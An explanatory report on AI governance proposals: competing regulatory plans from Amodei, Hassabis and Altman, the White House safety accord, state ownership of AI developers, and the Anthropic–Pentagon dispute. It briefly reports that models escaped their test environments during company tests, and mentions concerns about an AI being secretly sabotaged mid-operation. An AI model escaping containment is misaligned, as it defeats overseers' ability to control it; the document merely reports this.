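Altman has since continued to argue for an international approach and asked for firmer limits. In September he told the UN Security Council that frontier AI needs national and international standards. On November 30 he and Brockman called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Under their proposal, developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

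Hassabis has moved in the same direction. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that he stepped down from running Google's AI work in August, remains chair of Google DeepMind and plans to spend more time on policy. On November 30 he endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

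### How the three plans differ

Axios summed up the three plans as an FAA, a FINRA and an IAEA for AI. They differ most in who decides, when the rules become binding and what a company or country loses by staying out.

| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A federal agency, possibly with a judge's approval | A standards body with a mostly independent board, under federal oversight | An international forum led by the United States |
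| When rules bind | When Congress passes the law | After a voluntary period of unstated length | When governments agree to them |
| What outsiders lose | Nobody above the threshold can stay out; violators face fines or a ban on releases | Prestige at first, later the US market | Access to frontier models and to members' markets |

If an American developer found the tests too slow and refused to cooperate, the agency in Amodei's plan could seek a penalty for the incomplete evaluations without showing that the company's model was dangerous. Under Hassabis's plan, the company could skip the review during the voluntary stage and release its model anyway. Altman's forum could withhold other developers' models, but this would have little effect on a company that builds its own. To restrain that company, the forum would need its members to close their markets to it, including the largest, the United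 States.

Foreign developers are harder for all three to reach. Hassabis's mandatory test would apply to a Chinese model if its developer wanted to sell it in the United States. Kahn suggests that other countries might rely on the American test, as many drug regulators rely on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration. But the test would not cover a model that a government built for its own military, which would not need to be sold in the United States. Altman's forum could in principle cover such a model if that government agreed to join and let inspectors in.

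The plans could also work in sequence. A voluntary body could develop the tests, Congress could later make them compulsory, and an international forum could adopt them. Hassabis describes his plan as a starting point for shared international standards. But the voluntary stage could last too long, because every participant can claim to be cooperating and nobody has to set a date for the next stage.

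### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

For a few weeks, the government seemed ready to take up Hassabis's idea. Three days after his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The SEC would have overseen the new body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

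Anthropic, OpenAI and Google went ahead without the government. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that they had been discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called, on September 12, for companies to coordinate on testing. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

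Stan writes that the body's standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. Nobody has explained what the body could do to a member that broke them. The founders had approached two possible chief executives, Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* (2026).

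The only known open question between the companies, according to the same report, is whether the authority should test models itself or only write the standards. A body that only writes standards is cheaper and can start sooner, but someone else must do the testing. The obvious candidate is CAISI, the government's testing office, but people involved in the plan doubted that it had the money or technical capacity to test the most advanced models. If the authority did its own testing, it would have to hold its founders' unreleased models and might have to fail one of them.

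The companies' public positions suggest that they disagree about what the body is for. Amodei wants a law, so for him a private authority can only be a stopgap. In Hassabis's essay, the same kind of body would itself be the regulator, under federal supervision. None of the three companies appears to have announced the body's launch by early December.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence began with Mark Zuckerberg. At a state dinner for Xi Jinping in September, he sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson and they discussed AI regulation. He then talked to Jensen Huang about principles that all the big companies could accept, and sent a draft to other executives, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg and Huang both oppose strict rules on AI development.

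Trump signed the accord on September 29 with Zuckerberg, Huang, Amodei, Musk, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The accord calls for four layers of controls in each company:

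- Internal controls should monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure that models do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should make its own assessment of the controls.
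- An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and see that the company acts on them.

The line about hacking responds to real events. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that models escaped their environments during tests (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements for the US committee on foreign investment criticises its wording. The companies write that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. The official would strike both words from any agreement because nobody can prove that a company has broken a promise worded that way. The companies use "will" only when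 they promise to meet regularly. The official also found the text less detailed than the voluntary commitments the Biden administration obtained in 2023. The companies are firmer in a passage quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, where they declare that they "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it.

Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks, Trump's adviser, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The text is compatible with both views, since it says "it may make sense" to turn the four steps into law over time. Alex Pascal, director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks (WBOI, *Trump says top tech firms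 have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

The following Sunday, Trump put a new Super Intelligence Force in charge of the follow-up. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force*. On December 3 the task force met the six companies and agreed on the first dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

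| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

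The dates make the accord easier to check, because by New Year anyone can ask whether a company has named an auditor. But the accord sets no deadline for the audits and does not require them to be finished before the company releases its next model. Each company picks its own auditor, and the accord sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies also have to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. Unless the six agree on shared standards at their meetings, each auditor will be measuring a company against rules the company wrote itself.

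The government's own tests are no easier to examine. In August the White House decided not to publish the voluntary review framework it drew up under Trump's June order. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

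Two months after signing the accord, Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", as Ya Libnan quotes him.

### Regulatory capture

Critics of these plans warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own advantage. Sacks made that charge against Amodei's November proposals, arguing that startups could not afford to comply with rules that giants could. In remarks carried by Ya Libnan, he wrote that audits and risk assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when they sell a single family of models, but that such requirements do not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Axios had made a similar point in July, noting that the three companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require.

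The arithmetic supports him. If evaluation, security and legal work cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 40 percent for one with $50 million.

The usual reply is that small companies would be exempt. Anthropic's proposal would exempt a small company's custom models because it covers only large developers. Hassabis's plan might not. He exempts models below the frontier and gives startups as an example, but his test depends on a model's capabilities, regardless of its developer's size. A startup with 20 employees that adapts a strong open-weight model could produce a "Frontier-class" model and have to pass the same test as Google.

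The effect of the exemption would depend on how the body updates its benchmarks. If it raises the thresholds as the best models improve, small companies stay exempt, but so do models as dangerous as those it tested a year earlier. If it doesn't, the rules will cover more and more small companies. Exempting every small developer would answer the charge of regulatory capture, but safety advocates consider it dangerous because a small model that anyone can download and alter may have few guardrails left.

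Capture can also come from the people who write the tests. Kahn quotes Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, who called Hassabis's plan a "self-serving roadmap". Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* includes comments from Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. He thinks many of the safety concerns are sincere but sees a conflict of interest, since cheap open-weight models threaten the companies asking for rules.

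A rule can favor the companies that wrote it even if it names no one. For example, Hassabis wants developers to deal with serious vulnerabilities found after release, which is much easier for Google than for developers of open-weight models, who cannot repair copies already in use. Hassabis would reply that this is why open models need testing. He told Axios that within 18 months open-source models could contain biological and nuclear dangers that no government could control. If he is right, a stricter rule for open models is a reasonable precaution, even though it helps Google.

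Hassabis would guard against capture with a board that has an independent majority and seats for open-source developers. FINRA's board already has more public members than industry members, and complaints about FINRA have continued. Nguyen and colleagues go further by proposing to keep industry money out of standard-setting, which would protect the people who write the tests as well as their supervisors. The three companies' planned Standards Authority would have less protection than FINRA because no federal agency would have to approve its rules.

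## Public ownership and the idea of a government AGI project

Under the plans of Amodei, Hassabis and Altman, the developers would all remain privately owned. Some people who have worked on frontier AI think AGI will be too powerful to leave to private companies, and that the state should build it or own part of it. OpenAI has discussed giving the US government 5 percent of the company, and Altman has said that AGI might have been better as a government project.

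### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known forecast of a government AGI project in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the mood in Washington would turn somber "around 26/27", once AI had done something frightening, such as hacking critical systems on its own. He expected some form of government project to follow by 2027 or 2028, with a core team of a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site and Congress spending trillions of dollars on chips and power.

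He expected the leading developers to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. He did not think the government would need to literally nationalize any company. The developers' relationship with the Defense Department might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could go back to selling civilian products.

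Aschenbrenner presented this mainly as a prediction, though he also argued that the alternatives were worse. His precedent was the spring of 2020, when American officials went within weeks from playing down Covid to shutting down the country, and Congress appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. The idea soon reached Washington, where the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) then presented a year's research into how the country could set up such a project and keep it secure.

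As of December 2026, no such project exists. *Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard* (2026), which graded the essay's main predictions in mid-2026, marked this one "open" because the deadline had not passed. Aschenbrenner was roughly right about the mood in government. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos models alarmed officials, and in June the administration restricted models from two companies. But the developers have not merged, and Congress has not appropriated trillions for chips.

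So far, the government has built much less, and none of it amounts to an attempt to build AGI. The Super Intelligence Force deals with companies that build AI and does not build any itself. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is closer to a public AI project. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, but its 278 projects use AI to speed up scientific research.

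### Altman's remarks and his three endgames

Altman discussed the idea in a question-and-answer session on X around the start of March 2026. The Defense Department had just threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and OpenAI was negotiating its own terms with the department. According to Futurism, Altman wrote that it had long seemed to him that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though this did not look very likely "on the current trajectory". According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, he also thought a close partnership between governments and developers was very important, and said he had sensed the threat of nationalization behind many of the questions.

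A partnership and a government project differ in who makes the final decisions. During the same session, a developer asked Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, whether the company's contracts would oblige it to give the Defense Department access to an AGI. She said no: "We control which models we deploy". Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that Altman promised to defer to elected government on many questions but called its treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". So Altman was open to a public project in principle, but under the partnership his company offered, OpenAI would decide which models to release.

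In mid-October he told OpenAI's staff about three ways the race to superintelligence might end. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* broke the story, and other outlets have since passed on its details:

- **An inspection agency.** An international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would audit the most powerful systems before release and control how much compute the world uses, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026).
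- **A joint laboratory.** Altman called this the "Demis plan", after an idea that Hassabis had about ten years ago. The main developers would merge, or pool their work, in an organization like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund and run together. It would supply new models to the countries that took part.
- **One dominant company.** The first developer whose AI can improve itself would use the resulting wealth to cut its rivals off from chips, or "melt everyone else's GPUs". Altman named this the "Eliezer plan" after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, called it "terrible" and said he had included it only for completeness.

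Altman favors the inspection agency. According to 龙 in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, some employees took the third endgame as a dig at Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has ties to some of its leading figures. Altman told staff that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to promote. The first two paths would require large-scale coordination between companies or governments, and he said OpenAI could not give ground to its competitors in the meantime.

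Only the joint laboratory would change who owns frontier AI. Like Aschenbrenner's project, it would have the companies work together instead of competing, but for a different purpose. CERN publishes its results and has members from many countries, so a laboratory on that model could in principle admit China. Aschenbrenner's project would be secret, and one of its main aims would be to beat China.

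Someone would also need to check that companies kept to the limits on superintelligence that Altman and Brockman called for on November 30, but the government would not need to own the companies.

### The 5 percent stake and the public wealth fund

A government can also own part of a company without running it. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would hold assets tied to the growth of AI companies and distribute the gains to the public. In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government a 5 percent stake. Altman had first raised the idea of a stake with the administration in early 2025, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026).

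OpenAI's funding round in March valued the company at $852 billion, so a 5 percent stake would be worth about $42.6 billion. Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading developers would give up stakes of the same size, and a government vehicle such as a sovereign wealth fund would hold them all. Altman argued that this was the best way to share the benefits of AI with the public.

OpenAI's contribution would be worth roughly $125 for each of about 340 million Americans. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 4 percent of their value every year, each person would get about $5 a year. At today's valuation, the stake is therefore mostly symbolic. The payments would matter much more if OpenAI's value grew tenfold, or if AI took over so much work that people came to depend on income from capital.

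Trump has called government ownership of AI companies "a beautiful thing", and in early June he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take stakes, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake* reports that Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the administration by July, and that any deal would probably need an act of Congress. No agreement appears to have followed by early December.

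The stake would give the government almost no formal control. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) explains that OpenAI's nonprofit parent holds 26 percent of the stock but appoints every member of the board. The other developers have similar arrangements. Zuckerberg, for example, owns about 13 percent of Meta but controls 61 percent of its votes. An ordinary shareholder with 5 percent could not choose a director at either company or stop the release of a model.

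Special terms could change that, whatever the size of the stake. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim distinguishes nonvoting shares, which would only pass profits to citizens, from golden shares, which would let a government veto decisions that threaten public safety. The administration has used the government's golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. An equivalent share in OpenAI could let the government block a release while owning almost none of the company.

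Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own 50 percent of the large AI companies. Half of OpenAI would be worth $426 billion at its March valuation, ten times as much as Altman suggested. Half the stock would usually be enough to block a shareholder vote, but at OpenAI it would not give the government any board seats unless Congress or the company also changed who appoints the board. OpenAI can give its own shares away, but a law that took half of every company's stock would lead to demands for compensation. Congress might try to avoid these demands by making the transfer a tax payable in shares, which the companies would surely challenge.

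| Arrangement | Value at $852 billion | Control over OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Golden share | Close to nothing | A veto over the decisions listed in its terms |
| OpenAI's 5 percent | $42.6 billion | Almost none without special terms |
| Sanders's 50 percent | $426 billion | Half the stock, but no board seats under the present structure |
| Full nationalization | $852 billion | Complete |

Even a stake without votes could influence the government itself. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares a government that owns shares to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams." If an agency blocked a dangerous OpenAI model and the company lost a tenth of its value, a public fund with a 5 percent stake would lose about $4.3 billion, and every citizen due a payment would have a small reason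 to complain. Officials would also have a reason to favor OpenAI over a startup in which the public owned nothing. Altman's proposal for equal stakes in all the leading developers would reduce favoritism among those companies, but not their shared advantage over other companies.

Anthropic has instead pledged 5 percent of its shares to a new public benefit fund ahead of its stock market listing, according to a headline in The News International. The pledge would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation that Porcaro says the company is aiming for. Whether this counts as public ownership depends on who runs the fund. If Anthropic or an independent board runs it, the public could receive some of the gains without officials having a financial interest in the company they regulate.

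By late October the administration had announced 43 such deals involving shares or the right to acquire them, worth about $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. It has sometimes wanted control as well. In July, Commerce Secretary Lutnick asked a battery startup, Pure Lithium, for 51 percent of the company and rejected its offer of 9.9 percent, according to the Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt*. Pure Lithium refused, but AI developers might find that harder because they need federal goodwill on chips, power and releases.

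### The case for state ownership

Aschenbrenner's main argument is about legitimacy. If superintelligence is the most powerful military technology in the world, then whoever controls it has something like an army, and democracies decided long ago that elected governments should control armies. The head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Aschenbrenner also does not trust companies to restrain themselves, because their special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He probably meant OpenAI's board, which fired Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

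People with very different politics have reached a similar conclusion. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not be left to oligarchs. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), want AI that answers to the public instead of shareholders or advertisers. They would turn the companies' research into national laboratories under congressional oversight and run the data centers like public water or power utilities. They regard AGI as a fanciful goal, so their argument doesn't depend on superintelligence arriving.

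The second argument is security. Aschenbrenner thinks no private company could keep its model weights from a determined Chinese intelligence service, and that protecting them would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical guards for data centers. *America's Superintelligence Project* calls the American labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that agents of the Chinese Communist Party are already inside. The threat of espionage is a good reason for the government to help protect the companies, but a weaker reason to own them, because defense contractors are private and many of them work on secret projects under government security rules.

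The security argument also assumes that secrets would stay secret if no one stole them. Aschenbrenner expected open models to fade as the leading companies kept their methods to themselves. The scorecard marks this as his one clear error, because in mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were three to six months behind the American frontier. If that gap lasts, even perfect security would protect an American lead for only months. Those months could still be decisive if AI begins to improve itself very quickly, as Aschenbrenner believes it will.

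A single project would also end the race between companies, which may be its greatest advantage. If safety tests gave unclear results and researchers wanted to delay the next training run by three months, a private company that waited could lose customers, investors and staff to a competitor that didn't. Altman was describing this pressure when he told his staff that OpenAI could not give ground to its competitors. A merged laboratory could use part of its lead to study the test results.

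However, a national project would end the race only among American developers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the more closely American laboratories work with the state, the more Beijing will see them as part of a national security effort aimed at China. Beijing might then pull its own developers closer. An international laboratory would avoid this problem if China joined, but would be much harder to set up.

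### The case against

The strongest reason to oppose a government project is that it would put too much power in one place. Aschenbrenner replies that the American military could already seize power if it wanted to, and that courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have prevented this for centuries. But Amodei has pointed out that superintelligence would make officers' refusal a weaker safeguard, because automated forces might obey any order. Aschenbrenner uses the same reasoning against private companies, arguing that the head of one could stage a coup without the staff's help because AI would by then be doing most of their work. This argument also applies to a president, who would need little help with the same system.

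As some protection, he wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's main officials, since the original Manhattan Project was secret even from the vice president. Rival companies are also a check, though a cruder one, because no official or executive controls the only advanced model as long as several companies have similar ones.

Political interference short of a coup is also a danger. The R Street Institute argues that officials who own AI companies would end up deciding what their models may say. It quotes Greg Lukianoff, head of the free-speech group FIRE, who fears that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself".

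Critics also doubt that the government could do the work. The R Street Institute thinks markets find good ideas by letting many companies try and fail, while a state owner would have to pick a few in advance. Aschenbrenner's own example, the atomic bomb project, began slowly and with little money. The government first gave Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research, and only after months of waiting. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had first raised the alarm, believed that government slowness had delayed the project by at least a year. Aschenbrenner admits he is "not confident" that a government AGI project would be competent, but he thinks startups would be worse.

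Pay could be a serious obstacle. Schneier and Sanders would put researchers on civil service salaries and let those who were unsatisfied leave for any remaining private laboratories. Some would stay because they believed in the work. But a government that bought OpenAI and lost its best researchers to Google or a foreign rival would own data centers and a model that would be out of date within months. A joint venture like the one Aschenbrenner describes could keep paying private salaries, which is one reason to prefer it to a government agency.

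The Fifth Amendment would also require the government to compensate the companies' owners. Buying all of OpenAI and Anthropic, at $852 billion and $1.4 trillion, would cost about $2.25 trillion, or about eleven times the roughly $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders say Congress spends on research and development. If votes matched shares, the government could save money by taking only 51 percent of each company, though the remaining shareholders might sue.

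Porcaro describes a much cheaper way for a government to take over Anthropic. Under the company's planned structure, which is meant to protect its mission from investors, its Long-Term Benefit Trust will hold a single share that lets it appoint most of the board, and a company belonging to the founders will hold another with 50.1 percent of the votes. Neither share has any claim on Anthropic's profits. A government that seized just those two shares would control the company, and a court might set the compensation far below $1.4 trillion. Porcaro admits that the approach is new and that judges might be skeptical of it.

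Schneier and Sanders would have the government take over the two companies only if investors decided they were worth little. The takeover would then be affordable, but it would do nothing about the danger that worries Aschenbrenner, which is greatest when the technology is succeeding.

### Whether developers invite nationalization

Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, a data-analysis company and large military supplier, thinks other companies are giving the government reason to nationalize them. In March 2026 he said that if Silicon Valley tells people it will take their white-collar jobs and also refuses to help the military, it should expect the government to nationalize its technology. Futurism reports that Musk replied "Good point" on social media.

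Porcaro makes the same argument about safety warnings. The companies have spent years telling the public that their work is dangerous and that nobody should trust them to do it alone, and the government might eventually believe them. *The Cairo Review* says Anthropic has already conceded the main premise of the argument for state control by holding back Mythos as too dangerous for general release.

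David Sacks, Trump's adviser, has also warned about nationalization, but he worries more about the government than about what companies say. The R Street Institute quotes him as saying that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward". He urged fellow conservatives to think harder about the regulations they were considering, because they could lead to a "Central Government AI" with power over information and behavior.

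Karp is probably right about the politics, but his argument does not help a company decide what to do if the danger is real. A developer that kept quiet about a model's hacking ability would lower the risk of a government takeover in the short run. If the model then caused a disaster, the government would have a much better reason to step in, and the company would have hidden what it knew.

### Why soft nationalization is likelier than seizure

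*The Cairo Review* predicts that the United States will take control of AI companies in stages while leaving them privately owned. First, the government would monitor them through tests, incident reports and disclosure of large computing clusters. Then it would require its approval for some releases. Later, it would bring the companies into classified work and direct some of their computing capacity. The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI already look like the second stage, even though Trump's executive order described a voluntary system.

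The main reason to expect this path is that the government can get most of what it wants without owning the developers. Officials want early access to models, a say over dangerous releases, secure weights and reliable supply for the military. Contracts and orders can provide all of these. Ownership would bring lawsuits, compensation and responsibility for a consumer business with hundreds of millions of users. The developers also have cloud contracts, chip orders and energy deals that would be hard to unwind.

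*The Cairo Review* lists four events that could push the US government further: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, a major advance that officials learn about too late, heavy military dependence on AI, or a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. Some politicians are already preparing for that possibility. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence.

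People who expect a full government takeover can fairly reply that cost, legal trouble and a preference for free markets matter a lot in normal times, but would matter much less to a government that truly feared losing control of superintelligence, or losing it to China. Governments gave such concerns less weight in the spring of 2020, early in the pandemic. Soft nationalization is therefore the better forecast as long as officials see AI as a serious but familiar kind of security problem. It is less certain if they come to see AI as Aschenbrenner does.

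## Who decides how the military uses AI

Over the winter of 2025–26, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to get a contract with Anthropic that would let it use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a risk to national security. Two courts have since ruled on that decision, one for Anthropic and one for the department.

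### How the talks broke down

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a good working relationship until early 2026. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but they had always ruled out the two disputed uses. The court found that these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

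In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, kept exchanging draft language by email.

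Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

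Hegseth would have used that act, which normally only gives government orders priority, to remove a supplier's safety terms from its product. No court has had to decide whether the act allows this, because he chose the designation instead. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other treats Claude as essential. The remedies conflict, because one forces the company to keep supplying the military and the other excludes it. But both descriptions could be true, because a military that depends on a product has more to lose if the supplier withdraws it.

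Amodei published that statement on February 26, refusing the demand. According to DW, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote the same day that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides therefore seemed to want the same thing but disagreed over whether to put it in writing. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the department's latest wording came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

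On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designation, which reached Anthropic on March 4, was much narrower and concerned the department's own systems and contracts. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

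### Anthropic's case for refusing

Amodei gave different reasons for the two bans. He objects to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person, mainly because they are unreliable. He accepts that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but thinks today's models make too many mistakes. He offered to work with the department on making them more reliable, but it did not accept. A supplier that has tested its product is often the first to know where it fails, and it can refuse to approve an untested use without setting military policy, as when an engine maker won't certify an engine for an altitude it has never tested.

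Amodei justifies the surveillance ban by arguing that where mass surveillance is legal, this is only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. Agencies can buy data on the whole population, but before AI nobody had the staff to piece it together, so lawmakers had little reason to forbid the practice. A contract for all lawful uses would allow such surveillance until the law changes.

Amodei also wrote that the department makes military decisions and may choose its contractors, and he promised that Anthropic would help it move to another supplier. On this view, losing access to one company's model does not reduce the government's authority if it can buy a similar model from another.

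The argument's weak point is that someone has to decide when the law is out of date. Most companies could name a law they consider obsolete, and a supplier with different politics could use the same reasoning to refuse work on border enforcement or aid to an ally. The argument also depends on the government having other suppliers, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. If they all refused the same work, they would in effect veto it.

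### The Pentagon's case for "all lawful uses"

The department's strongest argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, while Amodei was chosen by neither. When the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to pause the designation, acting attorney general Todd Blanche said that operational control belongs to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company" (MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*).

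The second, practical argument is that commanders need to know before a battle that their equipment will do what they ask. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested at a meeting in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer could hardly phone for permission if a swarm of drones were seconds away from a base and only an automated system could respond in time.

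Thayer (2026) states the principle more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He writes that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations that depend on it.

On November 20, the day after Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq, Michael told CNBC that the company's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He argued that because the department's suppliers are largely weapons developers, a model they cannot use for weapons is a risk to the supply chain. The disagreement he described is wider than the one in the court record, in which only two bans were still in dispute,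 and the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

Either version gives the department a good reason to buy from another supplier. It is a much weaker reason to keep Claude out of non-military agencies or to stop a contractor from using it for unrelated business. In March, Judge Rita Lin wrote that if the concern was the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*).

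### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. It filed both cases on March 9. In California, Lin blocked the first designation and the two social media orders on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit left the second designation in force. It weighed what it called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military during a war.

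In Lin's final ruling on August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and that the department tests each new model before installing it. The government then dropped the memo's argument and said it feared that the company might secretly sabotage a future version.

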